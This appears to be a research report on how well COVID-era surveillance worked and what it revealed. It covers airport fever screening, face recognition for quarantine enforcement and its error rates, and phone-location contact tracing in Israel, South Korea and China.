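Mouchtouri, Bogogiannidou and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of imported COVID-19 cases worldwide*, searched official reports and newspapers for every case that travellers had brought into countries outside China between 24 January and 17 February 2020. They could establish where the infection was first detected for 271 cases in countries that screened arrivals. Airport screening found 14 of these (5.2%), observation of travellers after the airport check found 11, tracing the contacts of airport cases found 15, and quarantine of citizens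 flown home found 21. Doctors and hospitals found the other 210. The count relies partly on press reports and leaves out 67 cases with no known place of detection, but these limitations are too small to explain the gap between 14 and 210.

### Why the forecast was too hopeful

The best-known early forecast was that screening would find more infected people. Quilty, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of airport screening at detecting travellers infected with novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, simulated 100 infected people setting out on a 12-hour journey. They estimated that departure screening would detect 44, arrival screening would detect another 9, and 46 would go undetected (95% confidence interval 36 to 58). The figures add up to 99 because of rounding. Without departure screening, arrival screening would detect 53.

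The researchers presented this as bad news for screening at the time. Yet the 9 arrivals detected in their simulation, out of roughly 55 who had got past the first check, make about 16%, three times the 5.2% that Mouchtouri's team counted. Several assumptions help to explain the difference. In the model, everyone with symptoms had a detectable fever from the first day, and nobody took a pill to hide it. The sensitivity of 86% came from a study of influenza screening at an airport, where specificity was only 71%. Simulated travellers could also fly at any point from infection to well into their illness, although many sick people stay at home.

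The model is more useful for showing which diseases suit this kind of check. Even if scanners were perfect and every infection caused symptoms, screening would catch more than 90% of infected travellers only if the incubation period were no more than about a tenth of the time from first symptoms to severe illness. COVID-19's incubation period was a little over half that time.

Other forecasts that Kakulu and colleagues collected vary widely, depending on how many travellers the modellers assumed were already ill. The most pessimistic forecast put the maximum yield of entry screening at 8.8%, which was about right for Okinawa.

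### Taiwan's one in three

The strongest evidence in favour of screening comes from Taiwan, where temperature and symptom checks at airports identified 32.7% of 320 imported cases between 21 January and 6 April 2020, more than any other route. Quarantine found 27.7%, hospitals and clinics 23.4%, and contact tracing 16.2%. These figures, and those for Sydney, Mumbai, Uganda and Zambia in this table, come from the review by Kakulu and colleagues.

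| Place | Check on arrival | Share of cases found at entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 2009 swine flu | Fever | 3 of an estimated 48 or fewer, about 7% |
| 18 countries, early 2020 | Mixed | 14 of 271 (5.2%) |
| Naha, 2020–2021 | Thermal camera, then thermometer | At most 10 of 122 (8.2%) |
| Mumbai | Thermal scanner | None, while routine surveillance found 49 |
| Mutukula border, Uganda | Thermal scanner and laboratory tests | About 10% of imported cases |
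| Taiwan, early 2020 | Temperature and symptoms | 32.7% of 320 |
| Zambia, first 100 cases | Temperature, symptoms, exposure, tests, 14 days of calls | 35% |

The two best results come from places that did much more than measure temperature. *Analysis of Imported Cases of COVID-19 in Taiwan* describes how Taiwan inspected direct flights from Wuhan on board from 31 December 2019 and, in stages, ordered travellers from affected regions into 14 days of home quarantine. According to *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*, Taiwan's first imported case, on 20 January, was a 55-year-old woman from Wuhan who told the airport's health staff that she had a fever, a cough and shortness of breath. She went straight from the airport to hospital. A camera might also have detected her fever if she hadn't reported it.

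Taiwan's figure of one in three is probably accurate. Travellers there were observed in quarantine, so officials were more likely than Okinawa's to learn about infections the airport had missed, and their count of missed cases should be fairly complete. The result is evidence for asking travellers how they feel, testing those who feel ill and monitoring everyone else. Nobody has separated out how much the temperature reading added.

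Data from Thiruvananthapuram airport in India allow a comparison of symptom screening and thermal scanning. Before the country's lockdown, staff screened 46,139 travellers and picked out 297 by their symptoms and 23 with the thermal scanner. Six of these 320 had COVID-19. Afterwards, staff screened 44,263 travellers, picked out 671 by symptoms and 12 by scanner, and confirmed 45 cases. In both periods, staff identified more than 90% of the suspected cases through questions and observation.

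Kakulu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion than most, calling enhanced screening at borders effective. Much of their evidence concerns laboratory and rapid tests, which can find people without symptoms. Some of their detection rates also don't show what share of infected travellers the screening found. The highest, 77.9%, is the share of positive rapid tests at an Italian port that laboratory tests confirmed (212 of 272). The 57.8% for thermal scanning at Mutukula is likewise the share of suspected travellers who turned out to have the virus. That scanning accounted for about a tenth of Uganda's imported cases.

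### People who stayed at home

All these counts leave out anyone who decided not to travel because they expected to be checked. Dollard and colleagues thought that the American measures might have discouraged people with symptoms from flying. Mouchtouri and colleagues list the same effect among the side benefits that earlier studies reported, along with educating travellers and keeping flights running to affected regions.

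The evidence that screening deterred feverish passengers is thin. Takayama and colleagues found that Naha's cameras flagged fewer departing passengers than arriving ones, and suggest that the check may have discouraged feverish passengers from boarding or prompted them to get a test first. An insensitive camera would also flag few people, and the alarm counts alone can't show which explanation is right. A proper test would compare similar routes with and without screening and follow the passengers on both, which none of these studies did.

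Screening can deter only people who know they are ill, not those who feel well but are already infectious. It may also lead travellers to hide a fever. Staff at Jaipur airport in India reported passengers masking their symptoms as one of the problems they faced. Some travellers in Okinawa refused the second reading, probably because a positive test could mean days of isolation far from home. Mouchtouri and colleagues also warn of a false sense of security, as people who have passed a camera may trust the crowd around them more than they should.

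If screening does deter travellers, the effect depends on their believing that the check works. A sign and a visible thermometer might deter them as well as an accurate camera, and neither requires identifying anyone.

### Airport checks in 2026

The CDC stopped its screening on 14 September 2020, after concluding that symptom checks were ineffective at finding COVID-19 cases. It instead recommended tests before and after travel and better contact details for passengers. In 2026 American airports were screening again, this time for Ebola. McCarthy's *U.S. Begins Screening Some Travelers for Ebola at Major International Airports* reported the start on 19 May, the week an American medical missionary tested positive. By early June the CDC had added Atlanta, which was about to host eight football World Cup matches, according to Medical Daily's *Atlanta's Hartsfield-Jackson Airport Becomes an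 Ebola Screening Hub as World Cup Opens* (2026).

The decision is easier to defend for Ebola than for COVID-19 because people with Ebola do not usually infect others before they have symptoms. A traveller who feels well on landing is therefore unlikely to infect people in the queue, but can still fall ill days later. Kakulu and colleagues name Ebola's long incubation period among the reasons border screening often fails, so the check has to come with a way of reaching people afterwards.

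Russia resumed temperature checks for COVID-19 itself. In October 2026, the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) reported, Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport confirmed that officials from the consumer health agency Rospotrebnadzor were taking the temperature of passengers from Thailand. Thailand had recorded about 140,000 cases and 26 deaths since the start of the year. The broadcaster Vesti (2026) quoted a Telegram channel as saying that the officials boarded the plane with a thermal camera before anyone got off. Other channels said the officials checked only some passengers.

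## What did face recognition add, and how often could it be wrong?

Face recognition links a face to a record but cannot show whether the person is ill, so it helps in an epidemic only after a temperature check, a laboratory test or a border official has flagged someone. Officials and sellers said it could name people with a fever, open doors without contact, retrace an infected person's route through camera footage, and catch people who broke quarantine. An attendant, a ticket or a phone number could often have done the same.

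### Names and doors

An attendant beside a thermal camera can stop a feverish traveller without knowing who they are, and if the traveller has just left a plane, the airline has their name. A face match would help identify people who slip away, but only four flagged arrivals at Okinawa's Naha airport refused a second reading in more than ten months, so face recognition could have added at most four names there. If those four were like the arrivals who agreed to a second reading, there was about a 7% chance that any of them had a fever, though people who refuse may be more likely to be ill.

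The case for face recognition is stronger in markets and metro stations, where most people carry no ticket with a name on it. But the operator needs a database of the local population's faces. Ruili built one, and the gates in Beijing's Shijingshan district depended on one. Without one, an operator has a face template but no name, and would do better to ask for a phone number.

Contactless entry is an advantage over a keypad or a fingerprint reader, but a card or a printed code can also be contactless. South Korean venues managed with a roster or a QR code, according to Hackaday's *Facial Recognition for COVID-19 Tracking in Seoul* (2021). Face recognition also checks that the person holding the code is its owner, but an attendant can do that by comparing the person with a portrait on the phone, as somebody proposed for Shanghai's health code. The main benefits of a face gate, or of the face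 function of a digital sentinel, are therefore that it saves an attendant's wages and lets some people enter without a phone.

A gate that fails to recognise people in masks could even do harm, because people it rejects will probably pull their masks down and try again in a doorway with a queue behind them.

### Bucheon's plan to retrace routes

The most detailed plan for tracing by camera came from Bucheon, a city of more than 800,000 people on the edge of Seoul. *South Korea to test AI-powered facial recognition to track COVID-19 cases* (Cha, 2021), a Reuters report, draws on the 110-page business plan that the city sent to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Reuters got the plan from Park Dae-chul, an opposition lawmaker who called the project "neo-totalitarian". The software was to search footage from more than 10,820 cameras for an infected person, follow that person's movements, and show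 whom they had been close to and whether they had worn a mask. The ministry paid 1.6 billion won (about 1.36 million dollars) and the city another 500 million won. About ten staff at one public health centre were to start using the system in January 2022.

According to the plan, investigators spent 30 to 60 minutes on each infected person, working manually through card, phone and camera records, while the system would track up to ten people at once in five to ten minutes. With ten people at once, that is 30 to 60 seconds each, or 30 to 120 times as fast as the manual work. The mayor, Jang Deog-cheon, had made a bigger claim in his funding bid in late 2020, writing that a single recording sometimes took hours to analyse.

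All these figures are forecasts by a city that was seeking a grant. They also cover only part of a tracer's job, since someone still has to check the matches, identify the contacts and call them.

Even so, this use would be the hardest to replace with an attendant or a ticket. A phone position may place someone in a building and a card payment in a shop, but footage can also show who stood next to them and whether they wore a mask. It doesn't depend on memory or honesty, which mattered to the planners because patients did not always tell the truth about where they had been.

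Tracers still have to identify an infected person's contacts. A city official told Cha that the system raised no privacy concerns because it put a mosaic over the face of anyone who was not a subject. But a tracer who sees an infected man having lunch with a blurred stranger must identify the stranger by asking the man, checking card or phone records, or removing the mosaic.

The rules required a patient's consent to face recognition. The same official said that if a patient refused, the system could still track them by silhouette and clothing. This may have been less reliable, since people change their clothes every day and many wear similar ones.

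There seems to be no published account of whether the pilot ran, and no measured result. The ministry told Cha that it had no plans to extend the project to the whole country. The city later upgraded its camera system to prevent crowd crushes like the one in Seoul's Itaewon district. The Asia Business Daily's *Bucheon-si Establishes AI-Based Crowd Safety Solution for Real-Time Population Density Analysis* describes software that measures how crowded a place is, and does not mention contact tracing.

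### Moscow's watch list

Moscow already had about 170,000 cameras. By March 2020 the city had linked around 100,000 of them to software that could identify the people they filmed, according to The Jakarta Post's *For Moscow's quarantined, 100,000 cameras are watching* (2020). Police later used the same technology against a lone protester, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case.

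ABC News' *How Russia is using facial recognition to police its coronavirus lockdown* reports that medics photographed passengers from affected countries when they landed, and officials put them on a quarantine watch list. The software computed a temporary template for everyone who passed a connected camera, whether or not they were listed, and compared it with the list. When it found a match, it alerted a police command centre.

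Vladimir Bykovsky, who had flown in from South Korea, told ABC that he stepped out after a few days to throw away his rubbish and went back inside. Police were at his door 30 minutes later. The match was correct and police responded quickly, but this probably didn't prevent an infection, because Bykovsky had no symptoms and the camera that caught him was at the entrance to his own building.

The city also used the cameras for tracing. Meduza's *Moscow government uses new facial recognition system to enforce coronavirus quarantine* (2020) describes a Chinese woman who tested positive on arrival. Officials located the taxi driver who had taken her from the airport, and caught her meeting a friend in the hospital yard. The positive result turned out to be a laboratory error. A booking record might also have led to the driver, but not if she had paid cash at a taxi rank.

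Human Rights Watch's *Moscow Silently Expands Surveillance of Citizens* (2020) reports that Moscow's police chief, Oleg Baranov, claimed on 18 March 2020 that the system had identified 200 people who broke quarantine. The authorities later spoke of several hundred, and the rules applied to thousands of people. These totals don't show how many violators the cameras missed, how many alerts were wrong or whether anyone caught was infected. But they also leave out people who stayed indoors because they knew about the cameras.

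The journalist Andrey Kaganskikh tested the system by paying a dealer to run a search on his own photograph. He received about 200 images in which the system had supposedly spotted him. Many of the people resembled him, but none was him. This was a single search, and the city had connected only 3,000 cameras at the time, so he may never have walked past one. Kaganskikh thought the enlarged network would find him easily.

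### Poland's selfies

A phone's location doesn't show whether its owner has gone out without it, so Poland also asked people in quarantine for a photograph. Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe the Home Quarantine app, which the government launched on 19 March 2020 and made compulsory from 1 April. Users received messages at unpredictable times and had 20 minutes to take a selfie. The app sent the picture with the phone's position so that the authorities could check both the face and the address.

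The Polish government's FAQ, *Często zadawane pytania i odpowiedzi*, adds that users got two reminders before the system reported a breach to the authorities. The app was not required for blind and partially sighted people or for anyone who declared that they had no suitable phone. People who had tested positive were also exempt because the law put them in "isolation" rather than quarantine, so the app checked only people who might be infected.

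Unlike location data, the selfie tied a person to the phone. Police could also do this by visiting. Polish police told users in a leaflet that the app would spare them daily visits, but that officers might still call on people at random. AlgorithmWatch's *Inside Poland's stay-at-home "selfie" app* (2021) recounts the experience of Sławomir Gadek, who answered three requests a day in April 2020. Two officers still came once a day and had him wave from his balcony. By late 2021 the police had made more than 82.5 million visits to people in quarantine.

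Users shared tips for faking their phone's location, although the app would not run if it detected location-faking software. One reviewer complained that the police kept bothering him about requests he had never received, and a writer for AlgorithmWatch received none during ten days of quarantine in 2021.

For *'I would have Preferred an Ankle Tag'*, Wozniak, Kosch and colleagues (2021) interviewed 23 users, and one of the researchers kept a diary while in quarantine. They found that the selfie requests helped people build a daily routine and that some used the selfies to keep in touch with the outside world, though the title conveys one user's reservations.

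The software's accuracy at matching faces is unknown. Mileszyk and Tarkowski found no official documentation of this part of the app, and cite independent experts who thought the app probably used a ready-made component of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

### Misses and false matches

A face recognition system can fail to find a person who is on file, or match someone to another person's record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of both errors, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how to measure them.

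In face verification, the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below the threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above it. In face identification, the miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right record. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return somebody. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. The scores are not probabilities, so the "67% certainty" that came with Kaganskikh's images did not mean that two in three were of him.

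Even with a small false non-match rate, people who have to verify their identity repeatedly can have a substantial chance of being wrongly rejected at least once. Suppose that the Polish software rejected 1% of selfies showing the right person, and that a user sent three a day for ten days. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one rejection would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The government let people retake a rejected photograph, which would have resolved most of these cases.

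Comparing a face with many records raises the chance of a false match. If the software compares a face separately with each of N records, and each comparison has a false match rate of f, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a list of 100 people produces a false alarm for about 1 passer-by in 1,000, and a list of 10,000 people for about 1 in 10. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that the formula does not fit some search algorithms, which work differently.

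### A watch list with assumed numbers

Suppose that 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on a watch list, walk past a camera that compares them with the list. The software finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 of the others. The first row of the table shows the outcome, and the other rows change one assumption each. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Case | Listed people found | Listed people missed | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
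|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 listed people present, 1 in 1,000 wrongly matched | 18 | 2 | About 100 | About 15% |
| Stricter threshold, 1 in 10,000 wrongly matched | 15 | 5 | About 10 | About 60% |
| Only 2 listed people present, 1 in 1,000 wrongly matched | 2 | 0 | About 100 | About 2% |

As with fever cameras, most of the alarms in the first case are wrong because almost nobody who passes is on the list. If quarantine is working, hardly any listed people should be out, but there are still about 100 wrong alarms. Moscow's residents passed many cameras a day, and each pass was another chance of a false match.

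A false match in a shop mostly hurts the innocent passer-by, but a false match against a quarantine list can also hurt the listed person. Police may visit someone who never left home, and finding them there does little to clear them, since Bykovsky had gone out and was also at home when officers rang.

### Masks

NIST began testing face recognition on masked faces in 2020, when most algorithms on the market had not been exposed to them. For its July report, NIST (2020) ran 89 algorithms on 6.2 million photographs of a million people. It drew masks digitally onto border-crossing pictures and compared them with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. The effect varied widely between algorithms. In slides NIST (2020) presented in October, a wide, light-blue mask raised one algorithm's failure rate from 0.4% to 2.4% and another's from 1% to 43%.

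If a watch-list search were affected as badly as the second algorithm, it would find about 11 of the 20 listed people instead of 18. This is only a rough guide because NIST ran one-to-one comparisons on still photographs.

NIST (2020) published a second report at the end of November, covering algorithms that developers had submitted after the pandemic began. It also tested pairs of photographs in which both faces were masked. With a couple of exceptions, false match rates for these pairs were 10 to 100 times higher than when the stored photograph showed a bare face, which is a reason to register people without masks at a face gate. Masks that covered the nose or stretched across the cheeks caused more errors than small round ones.

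The test continued for years, and Neurotechnology, a supplier, counts 263 algorithms in it on its page *FRTE Face Masks Effects*. Apple's support page warns that face unlock is more likely to accept the wrong person among twins, lookalike siblings and children under 13, and even more likely when the owner uses it with a mask. A NIST scientist quoted this warning in a talk in June 2026.

### Crowd cameras in 2026

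Grother (2026) illustrates current accuracy in the talk *Face Recognition*. He put his own 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first even when the search used a picture of his head turned 90 degrees. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Suppliers still compete on NIST's tests, and the French firm IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in the search test in August. An operator still running software from 2020 does not benefit from later improvements.

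Grother says that a search will succeed every time if the software is a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has few quality problems. The last condition is the hardest to meet with crowd cameras, which often film people from above while they are moving, turned away or far off.

Grother shows that poor pictures cause false matches as well as misses. Both error rates rose as heads turned away from the camera, and comparisons with a face measuring only 32 by 24 pixels produced high scores for the wrong person. A blurred figure at the back of a station is therefore more likely both to go unrecognised and to be identified as somebody else.

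Neither Moscow nor Bucheon seems to have published error rates from its own cameras. Margarita Konaev of Georgetown University, a specialist on Russian military AI, told ABC News that face recognition is usually less accurate in large-scale use than in the laboratory, and that repeating Moscow's claims amounted to marketing for the city.

### Who gets the wrong matches

False matches are more common in some groups than in others. In Grother's 2026 charts, one verification algorithm was tested on men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold worldwide. It wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, compared with about once in 1,550 for two men born in Ghana and once in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam.

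The gap between groups can be larger in searches. NIST's 2025 guide gives an example in which the false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for European women, and the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. Part of the East Asian figure comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 eastern European women, so there were more chances of a false match. But that difference of just over threefold is far too small to account for a 200-fold gap, and it can't explain the West African figure at all, since the database held only 10,675 West African women. NIST warns against applying these ratios to other databases, and they vary between algorithms.

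Face recognition often misses people because of bad photography, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin, or a camera set at the wrong height for very tall or short people. False matches happen even in excellent pictures, so better lighting would not fix them. One cause is that developers trained the software on too few faces from a particular group. Members of that group are then falsely matched more often, especially when both the watch list and the crowd include many of them. Moscow's quarantine list in February 2020 included everyone arriving from China, so an algorithm trained on too few East Asian faces would probably have drawn a disproportionate share of its false alarms from other East Asian people in the city.

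In the United States, people have acted on wrong face matches, even though operators usually say that a person checks each match first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine wrongful arrests after mistaken matches by March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. Staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of wrong matches, and regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

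Whether human reviewers catch a false match also varies with the algorithm and its security setting, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026). When a good algorithm makes a false match, the two faces look alike, such as those of the strangers in Kaganskikh's 200 pictures. A health worker or guard at a busy entrance would have had only seconds to tell them apart.

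## Did location histories find people at risk, and what did they reveal?

Phone location histories found far more infected people than fever cameras did. By August 2020, Israel's domestic security service had used phone records to flag almost 30% of the country's confirmed patients as contacts of earlier patients. But only about 1 in 28 of the people it flagged was later found to be infected. Phone records are usually too coarse to show who sat next to a patient, but they can show roughly where the patient lives and works, which is often enough to identify someone.

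### How precisely a record places a person

Health agencies defined a close contact by distance and time. Israel's definition was less than two metres for at least 15 minutes, and the American CDC's was about six feet (two metres) for a prolonged period. None of the usual sources of location history can measure such short distances reliably, according to *The Limits of Location Tracking in an Epidemic*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) paper by Stanley and Granick (2020).

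A switched-on phone regularly contacts nearby masts, and the network operator logs which mast it used and when. A 4G mast in South Korea covers a radius of about 200 to 300 metres in cities and 2 to 2.5 kilometres in the suburbs. The phone connects to the strongest signal, which does not always come from the nearest mast.

Satellite positioning, or GPS, is much more precise. Stanley and Granick put its accuracy at 5 to 20 metres under an open sky, while Human Rights Watch gives 1.5 to 3 metres, which is closer to the best case than to everyday use. GPS does not work indoors, where the virus spreads most easily. A phone keeps no GPS history unless an app saves one.

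Card payments and venue check-ins give the exact address, but not a person's position inside the building.

| Source | What it records | Precision | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone masts | Mast and time | About 200 metres to 2 kilometres | Can't separate neighbours |
| GPS | Coordinates and time | 5 to 20 metres outdoors | Fails indoors |
| Wi-Fi | Nearby routers whose positions a company knows | Better than GPS alone | Covers only some phones |
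| Card payment | Shop and time of payment | The exact shop | Misses companions who didn't pay |
| Venue check-in | Door and time of entry | The exact venue | Doesn't show who stood near whom |
| Bluetooth | Other phones within about 10 metres | Estimates closeness from signal strength | Records no place |

Suppose a phone mast record places a patient within 200 metres of some point, in a city where 5,000 people per square kilometre are spread evenly. The circle covers π × 0.2², or about 0.126 square kilometres, and holds about 630 people. If the patient had five close contacts there, they would make up fewer than 1 in 100 of the people in the circle.

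If people were spread evenly, the number inside a circle would fall with the square of its radius. A circle with a radius of 20 metres would hold about six people, and one with a radius of two metres would usually hold only the patient. Real cities are less even, and a single tower block can put hundreds of people within 20 metres of each other on a map.

Two phones that connect to the same series of masts at the same times are probably in the same car or train, but two phones that share one mast for 15 minutes may belong to strangers in different streets. Mast records are therefore least useful for finding contacts among people who stay in one place, such as neighbours, office workers and diners.

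### Israel's security service

Israel used the General Security Service, or Shin Bet, whose usual work is counter-terrorism, to help trace contacts from 17 March to 8 June 2020 and again from 1 July. According to an Associated Press story in Arab News, the Health Ministry sent the service the names, identity numbers and contact details of newly confirmed patients. The service searched two weeks of records for phones that had been within two metres of a patient's phone for more than 15 minutes. Their owners then received an order to quarantine at home.

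The method is secret, and accounts differ on what kind of data it used. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz (2020) describe it as GPS data in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies*. In *Government Access to Mobile Phone Data for Contact Tracing*, a paper for the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, Panduranga, Hecht-Felella and Koreh (2020) describe it as location data from the phone companies. Either way, the software could only have estimated whether two phones were within two metres of each other.

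The best early count is in *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, a 2020 audit by the State Comptroller of Israel. By 3 August, the ministry had forwarded the details of 62,219 patients, and the service had examined the contacts of 43,250 of them. It located 499,577 contacts, or 11 to 12 per patient, and 17,719 of those contacts turned out to be infected. The table adds an earlier count from Ynet News' *Shin Bet coronavirus tracking* and the ministry's later totals from Arab News.

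| Period | People flagged by phone | Later found infected | Same share for human tracers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 29 April 2020 | About 80,000 | 5,516 (about 7%) | Not given |
| To 3 August 2020 | 499,577 | 17,719 (3.5%) | About 24% |
| July to December 2020 | 950,000 | 46,000 (4.8%) | 63,000 of 900,000 (7.0%) |

The phone method's lower figure, 3.5% against 24%, partly reflects whom each method found. Patients name their families first, and relatives who share a home with a patient are easy to find and likely to be infected. The service argued that it had found 40% to 60% of the patients who were not related to other patients.

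The low share also reflects a lack of testing. According to Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, only 20.7% of people who received a quarantine text had taken a test. If untested recipients were just as likely to be infected as tested ones, the true share would have been about 17% instead of 3.5%. It was probably much lower than 17%, because people with symptoms are more likely to seek a test.

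By the end of 2020 the gap in success rates was much smaller. Human tracing had expanded greatly after the army took it over in August, and the tracers probably reached many more distant contacts, which would have lowered their success rate. Israel Hayom (2020) interpreted the audit as favourable to the service, which had found 394,701 people against the tracers' 132,762. The newspaper called these people patients, but they were contacts, and finding three times as many is no advantage if most of them are healthy.

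The strongest evidence for the phone method is how little its results overlapped with the tracers'. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz cite an analysis by parliament's legal staff of all cases up to September 2020. Phone tracking alone had identified 30.87% of infected people, human tracers alone 31.19%, and both methods 17%. Neither method had found the remaining fifth or so. By this count, phone tracking identified about 48% of cases, well above the auditors' "almost 30%", so the two counts must have been based on different definitions.

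Without phone tracking, the programme would have missed many cases unless more human tracers could have found them. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, critics of the programme, think more tracers could have done so, and that the government held back money for human tracing because it already had the phone tool.

If everyone flagged between July and December quarantined for the full 14 days, people never found to be infected spent about 275 days at home for each infected person the phone method identified. The same calculation for the human tracers gives about 186 days.

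Some of the errors were obvious. Human Rights Watch mentions a woman who had to quarantine after waving from the street to an infected person at home. Arab News reports that a patient in one flat could send the whole building into quarantine. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz estimate the false-positive rate at 17% to 24% from the appeals that the ministry accepted. Accepted appeals are a weak basis for an estimate because people who appeal are not a random sample, and many could not get through to the ministry's overloaded hotline.

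Israel's phone tracking seems to have found a smaller share of cases as the epidemic grew. All Israel News reported a fall from 20–30% in July 2020 to 9% in January 2021, when a Supreme Court judge put the number of people wrongly quarantined at almost 400,000. In *The Technological Tracking Strategy during Covid-19*, Haleva-Amir reports that some Israelis bought simple phones or left their smartphones at home, and judges the programme ineffective. That seems too harsh, since the tracking identified 46,000 infected people in six months, though nobody appears to have measured how many of them it reached before they infected someone else.

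### South Korea's phone, card and camera records

South Korea rewrote its infectious disease law after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Health officials could obtain a patient's phone location, card payments, travel card records and camera footage without consent. From 26 March 2020 they obtained much of this data through a central computer system.

An investigator entered a confirmed patient's details and requested the records. The police approved the request for phone data, and the card companies' association identified the patient's cards. The companies then uploaded up to 14 days of data. A phone could generate about 2,000 mast records a day, or 28,000 over 14 days. The software discarded records that implied impossible journeys, separated places where the patient had stayed from places they had passed through, and mapped the route. The investigator then reviewed the route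 with the patient.

The developers reported that the analysis took 24 hours by hand and less than 10 minutes by machine, not counting interviewing the patient or finding and calling the contacts.

The main difference from Israel is that South Korean officials normally pulled only the patient's records and did not compare them with everyone else's. The response to an outbreak in Itaewon's nightclubs was an exception. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus Disease Exposure and Spread from Nightclubs, South Korea*, report that officials used phone locations, card records and visitor lists to identify 5,517 people who had been to five clubs around the start of May. Officials also used phone data to find another 57,536 people who had spent more than 30 minutes near the clubs, and the city texted them to suggest a test.

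By 25 May the city had done 35,827 tests on people it counted as club visitors, and 67 were positive. Kang and colleagues do not separate the texted group from the 5,517, but their figures allow a rough upper limit on the texted group's positive rate. If each person took one test, at least 30,000 of the tests were on people outside the 5,517. Even if all 67 positives were among them, the rate would be about 1 in 450. Tests on contacts of the known cases found 51 infections in 5,785, or 1 in 113.

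A low yield is easier to defend in Seoul, where people were invited to take a test, than in Israel, where they were ordered into quarantine, because an invitation is much less of a burden. The visitor lists were also poor. Only 41% of the people on one club's handwritten list could be reached (Gong, Moon and Jung, 2022, *Perceived usefulness of COVID-19 tools for contact tracing among contact tracers*).

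The government responded with KI-Pass, a check-in code for venues. One organisation held the visitor's name and phone number and another held the venue and time. Health officials combined the two records only when there was a case.

Gong and colleagues asked Korean contact tracers which tools were useful. Of those who replied, 86.3% rated card records positively, 83.2% KI-Pass, 80.5% GPS and camera footage, 68.9% statements from the patient or venue manager, and 21.1% handwritten lists. Only about one in ten tracers replied, and the survey measured opinion rather than cases found. The results suggest that tracers valued records that name a shop or venue at least as much as records of a phone's position. They complained about card records because one person often pays for the whole table.

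Supporters also point to the low share of Korean cases with no known route of infection. *COVID-19 Case Tracking System in Quarantine Policy* reports a share of 21.4% for cases up to 12 July 2021, compared with 60.9% in Japan, and credits the tracking system. But the two countries differed in many ways besides their use of phone data.

Early in the epidemic, the largest part of Korea's success came from testing whole groups. Clusters made up 66% of its cases in the spring of 2020, according to *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions*. One religious group, Shincheonji, accounted for 39% of cases, while contacts of individual patients made up only 10%. Officials could test a congregation or a hospital without using phone location histories.

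Older methods could also find infected people. *New framework to assess tracing and testing based on South Korea's response* describes an early outbreak in dance classes. Investigators traced 1,687 contacts and confirmed infections in 116 of them (6.9%).

### Location in Chinese health codes

The roaming data behind Chinese health codes could show whether someone had come from a risky area, but not who had been near a patient. Stanley and Granick cite a report that China looked into using phone mast data against the epidemic but found the data produced too many false alarms and wasted staff time.

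Scans at the doors of buildings, buses and metro stations were more reliable. Private firms offered coarser checks, such as a Qihoo 360 service that told travellers whether someone on their recent train or flight had since tested positive.

A rule based on a person's home region restricts many people for each infected person it catches. Suppose a city of 10 million has 1,000 infected residents, and everyone who leaves it gets a yellow code. If travellers are as likely to be infected as those who stay, the rule restricts 10,000 people for each infected one. That may still be worthwhile when a region with no cases is trying to keep the virus out.

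There seem to be no Chinese figures comparable to Israel's on how many people with yellow or red codes were infected. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, a systematic review, lists a Chinese study that combined phone locations, payment histories and manual tracing. The study's result was five out of 100 secondary cases, which is too few to show what the phone data added.

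Human Rights Watch reports that a yellow code meant seven days of quarantine and a red code meant 14. It also reports that the rules for assigning the colours were secret and that some people remained confined after their time was up. Without knowing the rules, people could not tell whether a location record had determined their code, let alone correct the record.

### Apps that recorded no location

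Contact tracing requires a record of who was near whom, but not necessarily where. Many countries therefore offered apps that used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in phones. Phones running the app exchanged random codes when they were close together. If a user tested positive and agreed, the app sent a warning to the phones that had received that user's codes.

The best evidence comes from the app for England and Wales. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers its first three months, from 24 September to the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people it warned later developed symptoms and tested positive, similar to the rate among contacts found by human tracers.

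Two methods gave different estimates of the number of cases the app prevented. The first estimate, 284,000 (range 108,000 to 450,000), came from a model of how many of the warned people were infected, how well they isolated and how many others they would otherwise have infected. The second, 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000), came from comparing neighbouring areas that were otherwise similar but used the app to different degrees.

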